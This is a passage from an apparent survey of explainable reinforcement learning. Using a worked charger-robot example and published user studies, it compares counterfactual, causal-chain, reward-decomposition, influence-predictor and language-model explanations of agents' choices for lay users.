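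That answer would satisfy most owners, but it leaves out how likely a fall is, because a set records only whether something can happen. A 19% risk and a 0.1% risk would produce the same sentence. It also leaves out the four extra steps, because nobody put "taking longer" on the list. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* keeps more of this information by calculating expected outcomes for each future step. For the short route, that would be a 10% chance of a fall on step 2 and 9% on step 3.

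### How much of the reward remains

The owner's sentence contains no reward number, but the bonus used to produce it depends on rewards and Q-values. A programmer could avoid this dependence by scripting the short route and running it.

The list of outcomes is harder to replace. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that it could contain the outcomes "the developer had in mind when designing the reward function". Such a list gives the user the terms of the reward function in words, each marked as positive or negative. The robot's list works well because falling and arriving are exactly what its reward function scores.

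Someone who had never seen the reward function would have to guess which consequences to list. Suppose they include "crossing the carpet", and the short route crosses one. The owner would then be told that on the short route the robot might fall and would cross the carpet. Both statements are true, but the owner can't tell from the comparison that the carpet has no effect on the robot's choice. If the list leaves out falls, the owner would be given only the carpet as a reason.

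Even a perfect list of consequences doesn't show how the agent weighs one outcome against another. Suppose one robot loses 50 points for a fall and another loses 500. Both choose the safe route and would give the same explanation. The owner then repairs the floor, which cuts the risk of a fall from 10% to 1% on each of the two dangerous steps. The short route is now worth 14.64 to the first robot, so it switches after retraining. It is worth only 5.68 to the second, which keeps taking the long route. An owner who knew only the consequences could not have predicted this difference.

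So the approach can work without the reward function, provided that the owner just wants to know what would happen. It is much weaker as an account of why the agent chose as it did. (Whether simulated futures match what the agent itself learned to expect is a further question.)

### Working out which alternative the user means

Van der Waa and colleagues assume that the user states an alternative, but people often leave it unspoken. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) examines how people fill in the alternative when a question leaves it out.

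In one study, 200 people were given 15 short scenarios, each with three possible alternatives to what happened. One group chose the alternative they thought the person asking "why" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). An explainer that has to guess the user's alternative should therefore look for what, in hindsight, could have happened instead.

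Language models varied in how well they guessed which alternative the user had in mind. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. Newer models may do better, but after a wrong guess the explainer will simulate the wrong alternative and accurately answer a question the user didn't ask. Asking the user what they had in mind seems safer.

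### Following a chain from action to goal

Some actions have no interesting consequences of their own. In the strategy game StarCraft II, building a supply depot destroys no enemies, yet an agent that earns reward for destroying enemies still builds them. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, explain such actions with a graph of causes and effects. In their simplified version of the game, the chain for a supply depot runs:

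build a supply depot → more depots → more army units → more enemy units and buildings destroyed

Each arrow applies only when the agent takes a particular action. For example, depots lead to more army units only when the agent trains soldiers. A person draws the arrows, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training. To answer a "why" question, the explainer follows the arrows from the action to the rewarded quantities at the end of the graph. It then reports the start and end of the chain and skips most of the middle to avoid overwhelming the user.

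To answer a "why not" question, the explainer compares two chains. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The explainer estimates that barracks would have been the right choice if the agent had three depots instead of its current one. It answers that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

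The stated goal doesn't distinguish the two actions, because barracks also lead to army units and destroyed enemies. The useful difference is between having one supply depot and having three, but the explanation doesn't show the user those numbers. A better answer would have been "I have one supply depot, and I would build barracks if I had three."

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing and could ask why it did or didn't take an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

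| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the basic causal chain made significantly better predictions than people given the list of variables or no explanation, but the gain was modest. The averages hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so people with causal explanations got about five and a half out of eight predictions right, and people with no explanation got just over four. The explanations had no significant effect on trust or on how well people felt they understood the agent.

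A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that the learned equations describe the game rather than the agent, so these explanations show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The same objection applies to the charger robot. A 19% risk of falling is a good reason to avoid the short route, but the robot may avoid it for some other reason.

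The follow-up trains a small decision tree to copy the agent's choices, aiming to represent the agent more closely. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the tree has a rule that depends on whether there are more than two barracks. The explainer lowers the number to just below two and checks that the tree's output changes to barracks. It can then tell the user that the number of barracks made the difference. The causal graph filters out any variables in the tree that have no causal connection to the action. These explanations are more trustworthy when the tree copies the agent well. It predicted the next action 97% of the time in StarCraft II but only 68% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. Both figures were higher than those for the earlier equations.

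The follow-up also adds the next step in the agent's plan. Thirty people had written 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour in their own words, often mentioning a later action that the current one made possible. One wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. The new explanations follow this pattern, which psychologists call an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. A neural network predicts the later, or "distal", action from the agent's past sequences. In the older explanation, the reason for training a marine is that it gives the agent more units. The new one adds that it enables an attack.

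In a study of 90 people, the extra step in distal explanations helped most when participants had to work with the agent. They chose what they would do next to support it, and 81% of their choices were right with distal explanations, compared with 50% with the older causal ones and 46% with none. In the other two scenarios, participants only had to predict what the agent would do. Distal explanations still did better than no explanation, but their lead over the causal ones (60% against 50%, and 80% against 71%) was not statistically significant. The extra step probably helped more in the collaborative task because a partner needs to know what is coming next to prepare for it.

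Both methods require someone to draw a causal graph by hand, which may not be feasible in a large domain. The graph also ends in the quantities that the reward function scores, so whoever draws it must know what those are.

### Writing the alternative as code

A foil policy made from bonuses suits questions about a few moves. It is less suitable when a plant engineer asks why a controller doesn't behave more cautiously, or why the plant needs a learned controller at all. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn such questions into something a simulator can run.

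Their test case is a system of four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. An engineer can propose three kinds of alternative in ordinary language. The simplest is a fixed action, such as holding one pump at 2.5 volts for a while. The engineer can also describe a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative", which the system converts into a number α:

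new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

Suppose a pump is at 4 volts and the agent chooses 8. With α at 0.3, the cautious version moves the pump to 4 + 0.3 × (8 − 4) = 5.2 volts, and then to 6.04 if the agent still chooses 8. An α above 1 makes the pump overshoot the agent's choice, which corresponds to "aggressive".

For the most ambitious kind of alternative, a whole new strategy, the system writes code. One language model interprets the question and passes it to a second, which writes a policy as a short program. If the program crashes, a third model suggests a repair. If it runs, a fourth checks whether the simulated behaviour matches what the user asked for, and sends the program back if it doesn't. The system allows up to ten attempts. A fifth model then explains the results to the user.

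In one example, the engineer asks what would happen if an on-off controller took over for 200 seconds, setting each pump to 8 volts when its tank's error was below zero and to 1 volt otherwise. The system runs both controllers and reports that with the on-off controller, the first tank's level would drop sharply below its target, while the second tank's would rise faster and overshoot. It also reports that the agent's policy is smoother and earns more reward.

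Unlike the foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues, the program does exactly what its code specifies, without gradually reverting to the agent's usual behavior, and it doesn't need the reward function. The risk lies instead in translating the engineer's question into code. If the code misrepresents the question and the checking model misses the error, the engineer gets a comparison that looks reliable but describes a strategy they never proposed. Kim and colleagues saw the coding model make such mistakes, for example failing to set a pump to its maximum whenever a tank was low. Adding the repair model reduced the number of both attempts and failures.

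The evidence so far is thin. With the best settings, the system identified the type of question correctly 97.5% of the time, but on only 90 questions written for the test, of which 10 asked for a new strategy. It accepts only simple rule-based strategies. Kim and colleagues tested it on this one set of tanks and ran no user study, and the language models they used are no longer the strongest available. The system is also intended for engineers who know the plant. Its answers refer to graphs of the reward, and for some questions it reads the reward function's code and splits it into parts, so in practice it too depends on the reward.

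### Offering alternatives that the user hasn't thought of

A user who dislikes the agent's plan may not have an alternative to suggest. *What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) describes an explainer that proposes routes visibly different from the agent's choice but nearly as good.

Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives divides a map into square cells and strings cells together into corridors. For each corridor, it trains a policy to stay inside. Leaving the corridor ends the run with no further reward, while reaching the far end earns the value of continuing from there with the best policy. The method keeps a corridor if its policy achieves at least a chosen share, such as 90%, of the best possible value.

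For the charger robot, the short route is worth 2.99/12, or about 25%, of the best value, so a 90% threshold would rule it out. (This is only an illustration, because the method's guarantees require non-negative rewards.) The owner would learn that the robot has just one reasonable option. That is useful because it suggests that a different route would be significantly worse, but it doesn't show how much worse.

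Brindise and colleagues tried the method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice where the agent slips sideways on 10% of its moves. A threshold of 99% gave one corridor from the start, and lowering it to 90% added another. In 500 simulated runs, the agent reached the end of the first corridor without leaving it 48.6% of the time. It did the same in the second corridor, which stops short of the goal, 72.6% of the time. A user who picked the first corridor would see the agent stray from it on more than half of its trips. The method can be used to warn users about this in advance, but the minimum rates it guarantees, 34.1% and 26.2%, are well below the simulated rates.

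The threshold is also a share of total reward, which means little to someone who doesn't know what the reward measures. A route that is 10% worse might be slower or more dangerous. The work is a proof of concept without a user study, so it is unclear how people would interpret such a menu.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for alternatives to an agent's actions that would have turned out better. In one of their examples, an agent sets a diabetes patient's insulin dose every few minutes. Given an hour of recorded doses, the method looks for a similar sequence with a higher total reward. The search can be restricted by a doctor's rule, such as a fixed dose whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. In the example, small changes to the doses raise the total from 12.8 to 13.7. A patient could not interpret those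 totals, but could compare the two glucose curves and see which one stays closer to the healthy range.

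## Naming the parts of the reward in everyday terms

An explanation based on consequences can't distinguish the charger robot that loses 50 points for a fall from the one that loses 500, because the robots differ only in their reward functions. Training shaped each robot's behaviour through its reward, so an explanation without the reward omits the reason for the behaviour.

The owner needs to know which events count toward the reward and how much each one adds to the decision at hand. The formula is unnecessary and can even mislead. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Yael Septon and colleagues, describes a Pac-Man agent that earns 1 point for a normal pill and 5 for a power pill. The agent concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains far more of them, but someone who read those numbers would expect it to prefer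 power pills.

### Splitting a Q-value

Reward decomposition provides this by keeping the parts of the reward separate throughout training. Other researchers had used the idea to speed up learning before Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned it into a method of explanation. A designer divides the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

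Q(s, a) = Q_steps(s, a) + Q_arrival(s, a) + Q_falls(s, a)

On the short route, the charger robot takes an expected 3.71 steps at −1 each, with an 81% chance of earning 20 and a 19% chance of losing 50.

| | Steps | Arrival | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | −8 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Short route | −3.71 | 16.2 | −9.5 | 2.99 |
| Difference | −4.29 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 9.01 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the bottom row as a bar chart, with one bar for each reason. The owner can see that falls are the main reason for the robot's choice and that the extra steps count against it. The unknown scale matters much less than it did for whole Q-values, because multiplying every reward by ten would make every bar ten times as long, and falls would still count for more than twice as much as the extra steps. A carpet on the short route would have no bar, because the robot earns and loses nothing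 by crossing it.

The bars also show how the two robots differ. The second robot, which loses 500 points for a fall, has a falls bar of 95, compared with 9.5 for the first. If the owner repairs the floor and cuts the risk of falling from 19% to about 2%, both bars shrink to roughly a tenth of their length. The first robot's bar, now about 1, no longer outweighs four extra steps, but the second robot's bar, now about 10, still does. An owner who had seen the bars could predict that only the first robot would switch routes after retraining.

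However, a single bar can't show whether a loss is likely or large. A 19% risk of losing 50 points and a 1.9% risk of losing 500 both produce a bar of 9.5. The owner would need to see the probability as well.

### The fewest reasons that justify a choice

Three bars are easy to read, but some agents would need many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 with over ten types of reward. For such agents, they define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of reasons for an action that outweighs all the reasons against it.

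To find it, the explainer adds up the disadvantages of the agent's choice, then adds up the advantages, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds that of the disadvantages. The safe route's only disadvantage is its extra steps, which lose it 4.29 points. Its advantage on falls is 9.5 points, which is already more than 4.29, so the explanation needs only that reason and can leave out arrival.

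If the safe route took 16 steps, the robot would still prefer it, by 4 to 2.99, but the disadvantage would grow to 12.29. Avoiding falls would no longer be enough to outweigh that, so the explainer would add arrival to reach 13.3. It would also look for the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both reasons necessary. The extra steps are enough, because their 12.29 points exceed the 9.5 that remain without arrival. The owner would hear that the robot avoids falls and arrives more reliably, and that it needs both reasons because the route is so much longer.

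The result depends on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the designer had listed falls on step 2 and falls on step 3 as separate types, worth 5 and 4.5 points. On the original 8-step route, falls on step 2 alone would outweigh the extra steps. The explanation would mention only the hazard on step 2, and an owner who fixed that part of the floor might be surprised that the robot still took the long way.

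### Learning the parts correctly

The bars are useful as forecasts only if the agent learns each part for the behaviour it will actually follow. An earlier algorithm, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each part as though the agent will later do whatever gives that part its highest value, so the sum can be too high. Suppose the charger robot can wait at the fork. The steps part for waiting is −1 − 3.71 = −4.71, based on taking the short route afterwards. The arrival part is 20, based on taking the safe route, and the falls part is 0. These add up to 15.29, although waiting is worth only 11. Since 15.29 is more than the 12 for setting off, the robot waits, faces the same choice again, and never leaves.

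Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its bars showed that it avoided the treasure because reaching it would end the run, and the gold part predicted that the agent would collect gold if the run continued.

Their correction is to make all the parts agree on what happens next. Each one moves towards

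r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of that type and a⁺ is the next action with the highest total across all parts. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the small grid world the network version came close to the true values.

Correct bars can still surprise a layperson. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence on the lander's decisions, even near the ground. Rewards tied to speed and distance from the landing pad mattered most. These were shaping rewards, which designers add to make learning easier. An engineer would want to know this, but a passenger who asked why the lander fired its engine might expect to hear about crashing. The reward function may not match its designers' purpose,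 and a faithful explanation of it will include the mismatch.

### What laypeople made of the bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, by Andrew Anderson and colleagues, tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points, and they predicted each attack before seeing it. The agent's reward was divided into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps showing which properties of the objects affected the agent's values, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

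At the end, all the participants described how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did significantly better than those who hadn't. People who had seen saliency maps also did better than those who hadn't, but the difference was not significant.

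The bars also revealed a fault that was not visible in the agent's behaviour. The agent had learned its values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked its own side at random. After training, it attacked friends only when it had no other option, but its bars still showed large expected losses from damaging friends, even for attacks on enemies. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the bars.

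The results for prediction were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied between situations, and no group improved during the session. At three of the decision points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. One participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some with both tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time in 17 cases, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the work, calls the combination "far from a panacea".

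Septon and colleagues asked people what an agent prioritized most, a question that suits reward bars better. They ran one study with 127 people and a driving game, and another with 159 people and Pac-Man. The agents differed in how much their training had rewarded each type of event. One driving agent, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. Participants compared the types in pairs and said which one the agent prioritized more. Some saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without them. The images and videos showed either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or random moments from the agent's runs.

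People with bars did significantly better in both games, whichever way the moments were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS videos beat videos of random moments only in Pac-Man. For the fast driver, whose top two priorities were close together, the average scores were:

| | Important moments | Random moments |
|---|---|---|
| Images with reward bars | 55% | 44% |
| Videos only | 26% | 18% |

This is good evidence that named parts help people identify priorities, but the test favoured the bars because participants ranked the same types of reward that the bars displayed. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have been too well suited to the task. They trained their agents with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, in which the agent picks the action with the highest sum, so the bars show what determined each choice but may not accurately predict what would have happened next. People who saw the bars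 were right more often than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

### Adding a predictor for each source of reward

Reward decomposition changes how the agent itself learns. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, whose revised version by Amal Alabdulkarim and colleagues appeared in 2025, leaves the agent alone and trains extra models beside it. There is one model, an influence predictor, for each source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase. It learns from the agent's experience but receives only the reward from its own source, and it has no effect on what the agent does:

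U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The vertical bars turn a penalty into a positive number, so the predictor measures the strength of a source whether it is good or bad. Because the formula takes the maximum over later actions, the predictor for falls values each state as if the robot were trying to fall. A high value means that the robot could easily fall, which isn't the same as the agent expecting a fall. In the grid-world experiment, the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the agent, so a source's influence roughly halved with each step away from it.

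When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the explainer simulates the agent's path and the user's path. It then compares each predictor's average value along the two. For the charger robot, with a discount factor of 0.5, the falls predictor gives these values:

| | At the fork | Before step 2 | Before step 3 | Before step 4 | Later steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 3.63 | 7.25 | 5 | 0 | none | 3.97 |
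| Safe route | 3.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

A template turns the difference into a sentence. The owner would read that the short route passes through regions influenced by falls and that the long route "feels safer". The phrase refers to a lower average, not to anything the robot feels.

The method works best when rewards come from particular places. The charger robot also loses a point on every step, wherever it is. If the robot can wait, a predictor for that penalty gives 2 in every state on both routes, so the explanation couldn't show that the safe route is longer.

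The predictors only approximate the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested them by adding up the good influences, subtracting the bad ones and choosing the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's choice 72% of the time in the grid world, and more than 90% of the time where influences were strong. In their second, more complex game, it matched 73% of the time. So an explanation may sometimes give reasons that would have led to a different action.

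### Two studies of those explanations

In the first study, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a grid world would go up or down on its way to a goal. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then kept the same shapes dangerous for two more rounds. After each round, participants saw the agent's actual path, and most also received an explanation.

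| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 67% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the advantage over no explanation was statistically significant. Participants rated the influence explanations 4.38 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.28 for the Q-values and 3.0 for the heat map. Much of the difference is probably because only the influence explanations named the dangerous shape. That is a benefit of naming the parts, but a plain statement that "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked equally well.

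The second study, with 96 people, used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The agent, called Jade, had to gather materials and make tools to dig up a diamond. Fifteen predictors tracked sources of reward such as collecting wood or fighting zombies. To stop participants from relying on what they knew of Minecraft, the researchers changed the pictures, turning trees into rocks and zombies into ducks.

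Participants saw Jade choose between two options, received an explanation and then made a prediction about a new situation. With influence explanations, the share of correct answers rose from 41% before the explanation to 72% after it. The share stayed at 28% for people who received the agent's numerical values and went from 38% to 34% for people who received no explanation. The influence group was also significantly better at ranking Jade's priorities.

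These gains are larger than those in the first study, but harder to interpret. The researchers used the same predictors to generate the explanations and to define the correct prediction, which was the option with the strongest influence. The ordering task likewise covered factors listed in the explanations. High scores therefore show that people could understand and apply what they read, but not necessarily that they understood the agent. Some participants still wanted to know Jade's overall goal, and one said the descriptions covered what Jade was doing "but not necessarily why".

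### Splitting the reward by time

Towers and colleagues divide a Q-value by when each reward will arrive instead of where it comes from. The agent's network outputs a list of expected rewards, one for each of the next N steps, and a final number for everything later. For the drone that prefers four coins to a treasure chest, the discounted lists are:

- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

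The lists show when each action is predicted to bring rewards, which their sums, 3.52 and 3.26, do not. In the submarine game Seaquest, the same comparison shows that firing brings a reward now and waiting brings a similar one slightly later. The forecasts then converge, so the choice hardly matters in the long run.

Timing alone doesn't tell a layperson what the rewards are for. The table below splits the short route's Q-value both ways:

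| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | −1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 | −3.71 |
| Falls | 0 | −5 | −4.5 | 0 | −9.5 |
| Arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| All rewards | −1 | −6 | −5.4 | 15.39 | 2.99 |

Temporal decomposition produces the bottom row, and reward decomposition produces the right-hand column. The owner could tell from the bottom row that something bad may happen on steps 2 and 3, but not that it is a fall. With the whole table, the owner could tell both what may happen and when. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the methods in future work.

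*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes the original charts as suitable for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning. For everyone else, a language model summarises the forecasts in words. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested whether users could identify an agent's goal from such summaries.

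### What naming the parts costs

Someone has to name the parts of the reward. Alabdulkarim and colleagues have the reward function return a phrase with each number, such as "fall down stairs" with −1. A vague or mistaken phrase would appear unchanged in the explanation. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which parts they find meaningful and dividing the reward accordingly, though they didn't try this.

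Language models can do some of the labelling. In the system built by Kim and colleagues, a model rewrites a reward function's code to return each part separately and gives each part a concise name. This saves labour only for someone who has the code. Rewriting the code also doesn't separate the Q-values that a trained agent has learned. An explainer could use the new code to score simulated runs part by part, but those totals would measure the rewards in the simulation, not the agent's estimates.

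Like reward decomposition, influence predictors require access to training. Temporal decomposition partly avoids this for finished agents. Towers and colleagues trained new networks to imitate Atari agents that others had already trained, while also learning the forecasts. Each training run took about seven hours, and the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in the three games tested. But the method still requires the environment and its rewards, and the explanations describe the new agent. If the two agents estimate future rewards differently, the new agent's forecasts may explain the original's choices incorrectly.

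Sometimes the reward has no parts to name. In training from human preferences, people compare examples of behaviour, a model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the agent trains on that model's score. The score may reflect safety, politeness and length, but it is a single number. The code doesn't specify how much each quality contributed, so a designer can't separate them by relabelling. The learned judges of robot video described earlier can pose the same problem.

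Developers can avoid it by building the reward from several scores from the start. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) does this to improve performance. Its rewards include one for how well the model's text matches the scene and another for turning what the model perceives into a suitable reply. Removing either one made the model worse, and removing the second did more damage, especially to how natural its conversation was. Such tests show what each part contributes to training, but not why the model gave a particular reply. To explain a reply, the model would also need a separate forecast for each score, and users would still have to trust that each score measures what its name suggests.

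## Writing explanations in plain language from observed behaviour

The owner of a finished robot had no part in its training, so they cannot use most methods that split up the reward. They can still record what the robot does and have a language model turn the recordings into a written account, which laypeople can read without learning what a Q-value or a reward bar is. The approach suits almost any agent, whatever its internal workings, as long as someone can describe its situations and actions in words. A language model can also read dozens of runs, report a pattern that someone watching five clips would miss, and answer follow-up questions.

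An explanation of an agent's behaviour can be fluent and convincing without being true. Recordings of the behaviour don't include the agent's reasons, so the explainer has to get them from somewhere else.

### Imitating human commentary

Early work trained models on the reasons people gave for their own moves. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a neural network to comment on moves in Frogger as a human player would. (*Rationalization* (2017) had tried the idea with recordings of 12 players.) Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could say why they had made it, which produced spoken reasons for more than 2,000 moves. The network, of a type common in machine translation, learned to turn the board layout and the latest move into a sentence, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto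 the next log."

Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences rationales and acknowledge that they "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". The network learns what a person would probably say about a move, but nothing in its training connects the sentence to an agent's reasons.

In a study of 128 people, participants rated the rationales well above comments picked at random from the players' recordings, but below the best human comments. Another 65 people compared two versions of the network. One received only the area around the frog, and the other received the whole board and gave more detailed reasons. Participants said, by 48 to 15, that the detailed version gave them more confidence in the agent. Both studies measured only what people thought of the rationales. The moves also came from human players, so a human-sounding reason had a good chance of being right, and an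 agent that plays unlike a person would be a harder test.

### Giving a language model the agent's rules

Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as unknown and use a decision tree that imitates the agent. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. When a user asks about a decision, the program follows the tree from the top to the chosen action and lists the answers along the way, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". A language model then writes the explanation from this list, known as the decision path, together with the action, a description of the environment and three worked examples. The prompt also includes a warning that the agent's decisions may not be the best ones.

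The main test was a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The agents followed one of three strategies. Some dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, some explored every room first, and some ignored everything and moved in a fixed pattern.

The decision path is useful because it shows what the agent ignores. Suppose the engineer walks east while rubble is visible elsewhere. If the path contains only questions about which rooms the agents have explored, the engineer is probably exploring, but if it contains questions about rubble, the engineer is probably on the way to clear some.

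Zhang and colleagues paid special attention to ambiguous states, in which an agent that rescues first and one that searches first would make the same move now but different moves next. They had GPT-4 write explanations with the decision path, with a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead, or with neither. A human expert then checked 20 explanations of each kind. The table shows how often they identified the agent's strategy. (The last column covers ordinary states.)

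| What GPT-4 received besides the current state and action | Rescues first | Searches first | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Sample of past behaviour | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, which is what most people would expect in a rescue mission. Its explanations therefore looked fairly good when the agent was rescuing and useless when it wasn't. Similarly, a language model told only that the charger robot took the longer of two routes might write that the short one was blocked. An explainer that assumes the agent is behaving normally is least reliable when the agent does something odd, which is when people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

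The 0% scores have two causes. When GPT-4 was given only the current state and action, it had no evidence to distinguish the strategies, so even a perfect reasoner could only have guessed. The sample of past behaviour contained that evidence, but GPT-4 failed to use it. A current model might do much better with the same sample, which might make the decision tree unnecessary.

The path revealed an agent's strategy better than its goal. In ambiguous states, only 35% of the path-based explanations of searching agents named the right goal. The path also gives little information about what the agent will do next when the current move completes a goal. For agents that rescue first, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of such cases when given the path, and in 75% when given the sample of past behaviour.

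### How much the explainer was told

These results come from favourable conditions. The prompt gave GPT-4 three worked examples, one from each strategy it had to recognise. The agents also followed hand-written rules instead of learning from a reward. This let Zhang and colleagues check each explanation against the agent's true strategy, but such rules may be easier to copy with a decision tree than a policy learned by a neural network.

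Even so, the decision trees copied the agents imperfectly, matching between 83% and 100% of their actions in the rescue task, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, a simple navigation task. The system explains an action only when the tree would have selected it too. This removes the obvious failures, but the tree can select the same action as the agent on a different basis.

The explainer did not have the reward function, but its prompts gave it strong hints about the task. The rescue prompt describes a mission with victims to save, and a worked example for Pac-Man explains a move as a way to increase the score. The charger robot's explainer would need similar help. If the description of the house didn't mention that the short route was hazardous, no decision path could show it, because the tree can split only on features included in the state.

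DAgger needs access to the agent as well as recordings, because it queries the agent as it trains the tree. The charger robot's recordings contain no positions on the short route, so a tree trained only on them would give unsupported predictions of how the robot behaves there.

### Better predictions, unnoticed errors

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people, most of them students. Participants watched an agent move around the rescue grid, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the decision path, the sample of past behaviour, a human expert, or a template that just wrote out the path.

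People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with none, but the paper gives two figures for the size of the improvement. The main text gives an odds ratio of 4.0, meaning that the odds of a correct prediction were four times higher. The appendix gives 14.2 for this comparison and 4.0 for the comparison with the template. The appendix is more plausible, because if the main text were right, reading the tree's rules in template form would have made people much worse at predicting than reading nothing.

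Participants' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy between path-based and expert-written explanations. The test rested on only 16 cases in which a participant was right with one and wrong with the other, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally good. When participants chose which explanation was more helpful, they significantly preferred the expert's. They did not significantly prefer path-based explanations to those written from past behaviour, although the path-based ones led to much better predictions.

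Language models also invent facts, an error known as hallucination. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work with the same 90% and 0% results, reports how often this happened. Depending on the situation, up to 15% of path-based explanations contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. When the model had no information about the agent's behaviour beyond its current move, 12% to 60% of explanations did.

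Participants in the 29-person study marked anything in an explanation that they thought was false. Their marks had no significant relationship to the real errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented facts. The data are too limited to settle this, because the odds ratio was 1.6 and the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. Participants may have been anything from fairly good at spotting errors to worse than chance. However, a preference study of 40 people in the 2023 version is consistent with the conclusion. Half of the explanations written from past behaviour contained an invented fact, and participants were no less likely to prefer those than the accurate ones.

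In interviews after the later study, some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the correct one. They reasoned that it could be true of some other agent.

Follow-up questions may help, but only if the reader thinks to ask them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave ten people five minutes to question the language model about each explanation. The participants found this helpful when the agent searched first and unhelpful when it rescued first. Like GPT-4, they had expected it to rescue first, so only the searching agent surprised them. A reader who shares an explainer's wrong assumption will find the explanation natural and have no reason to question it.

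### Summarising a whole policy

A global explanation describes how an agent behaves in general. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) produces one by giving a language model the logs of many runs. Most of its tests use a grid puzzle in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door within 70 steps.

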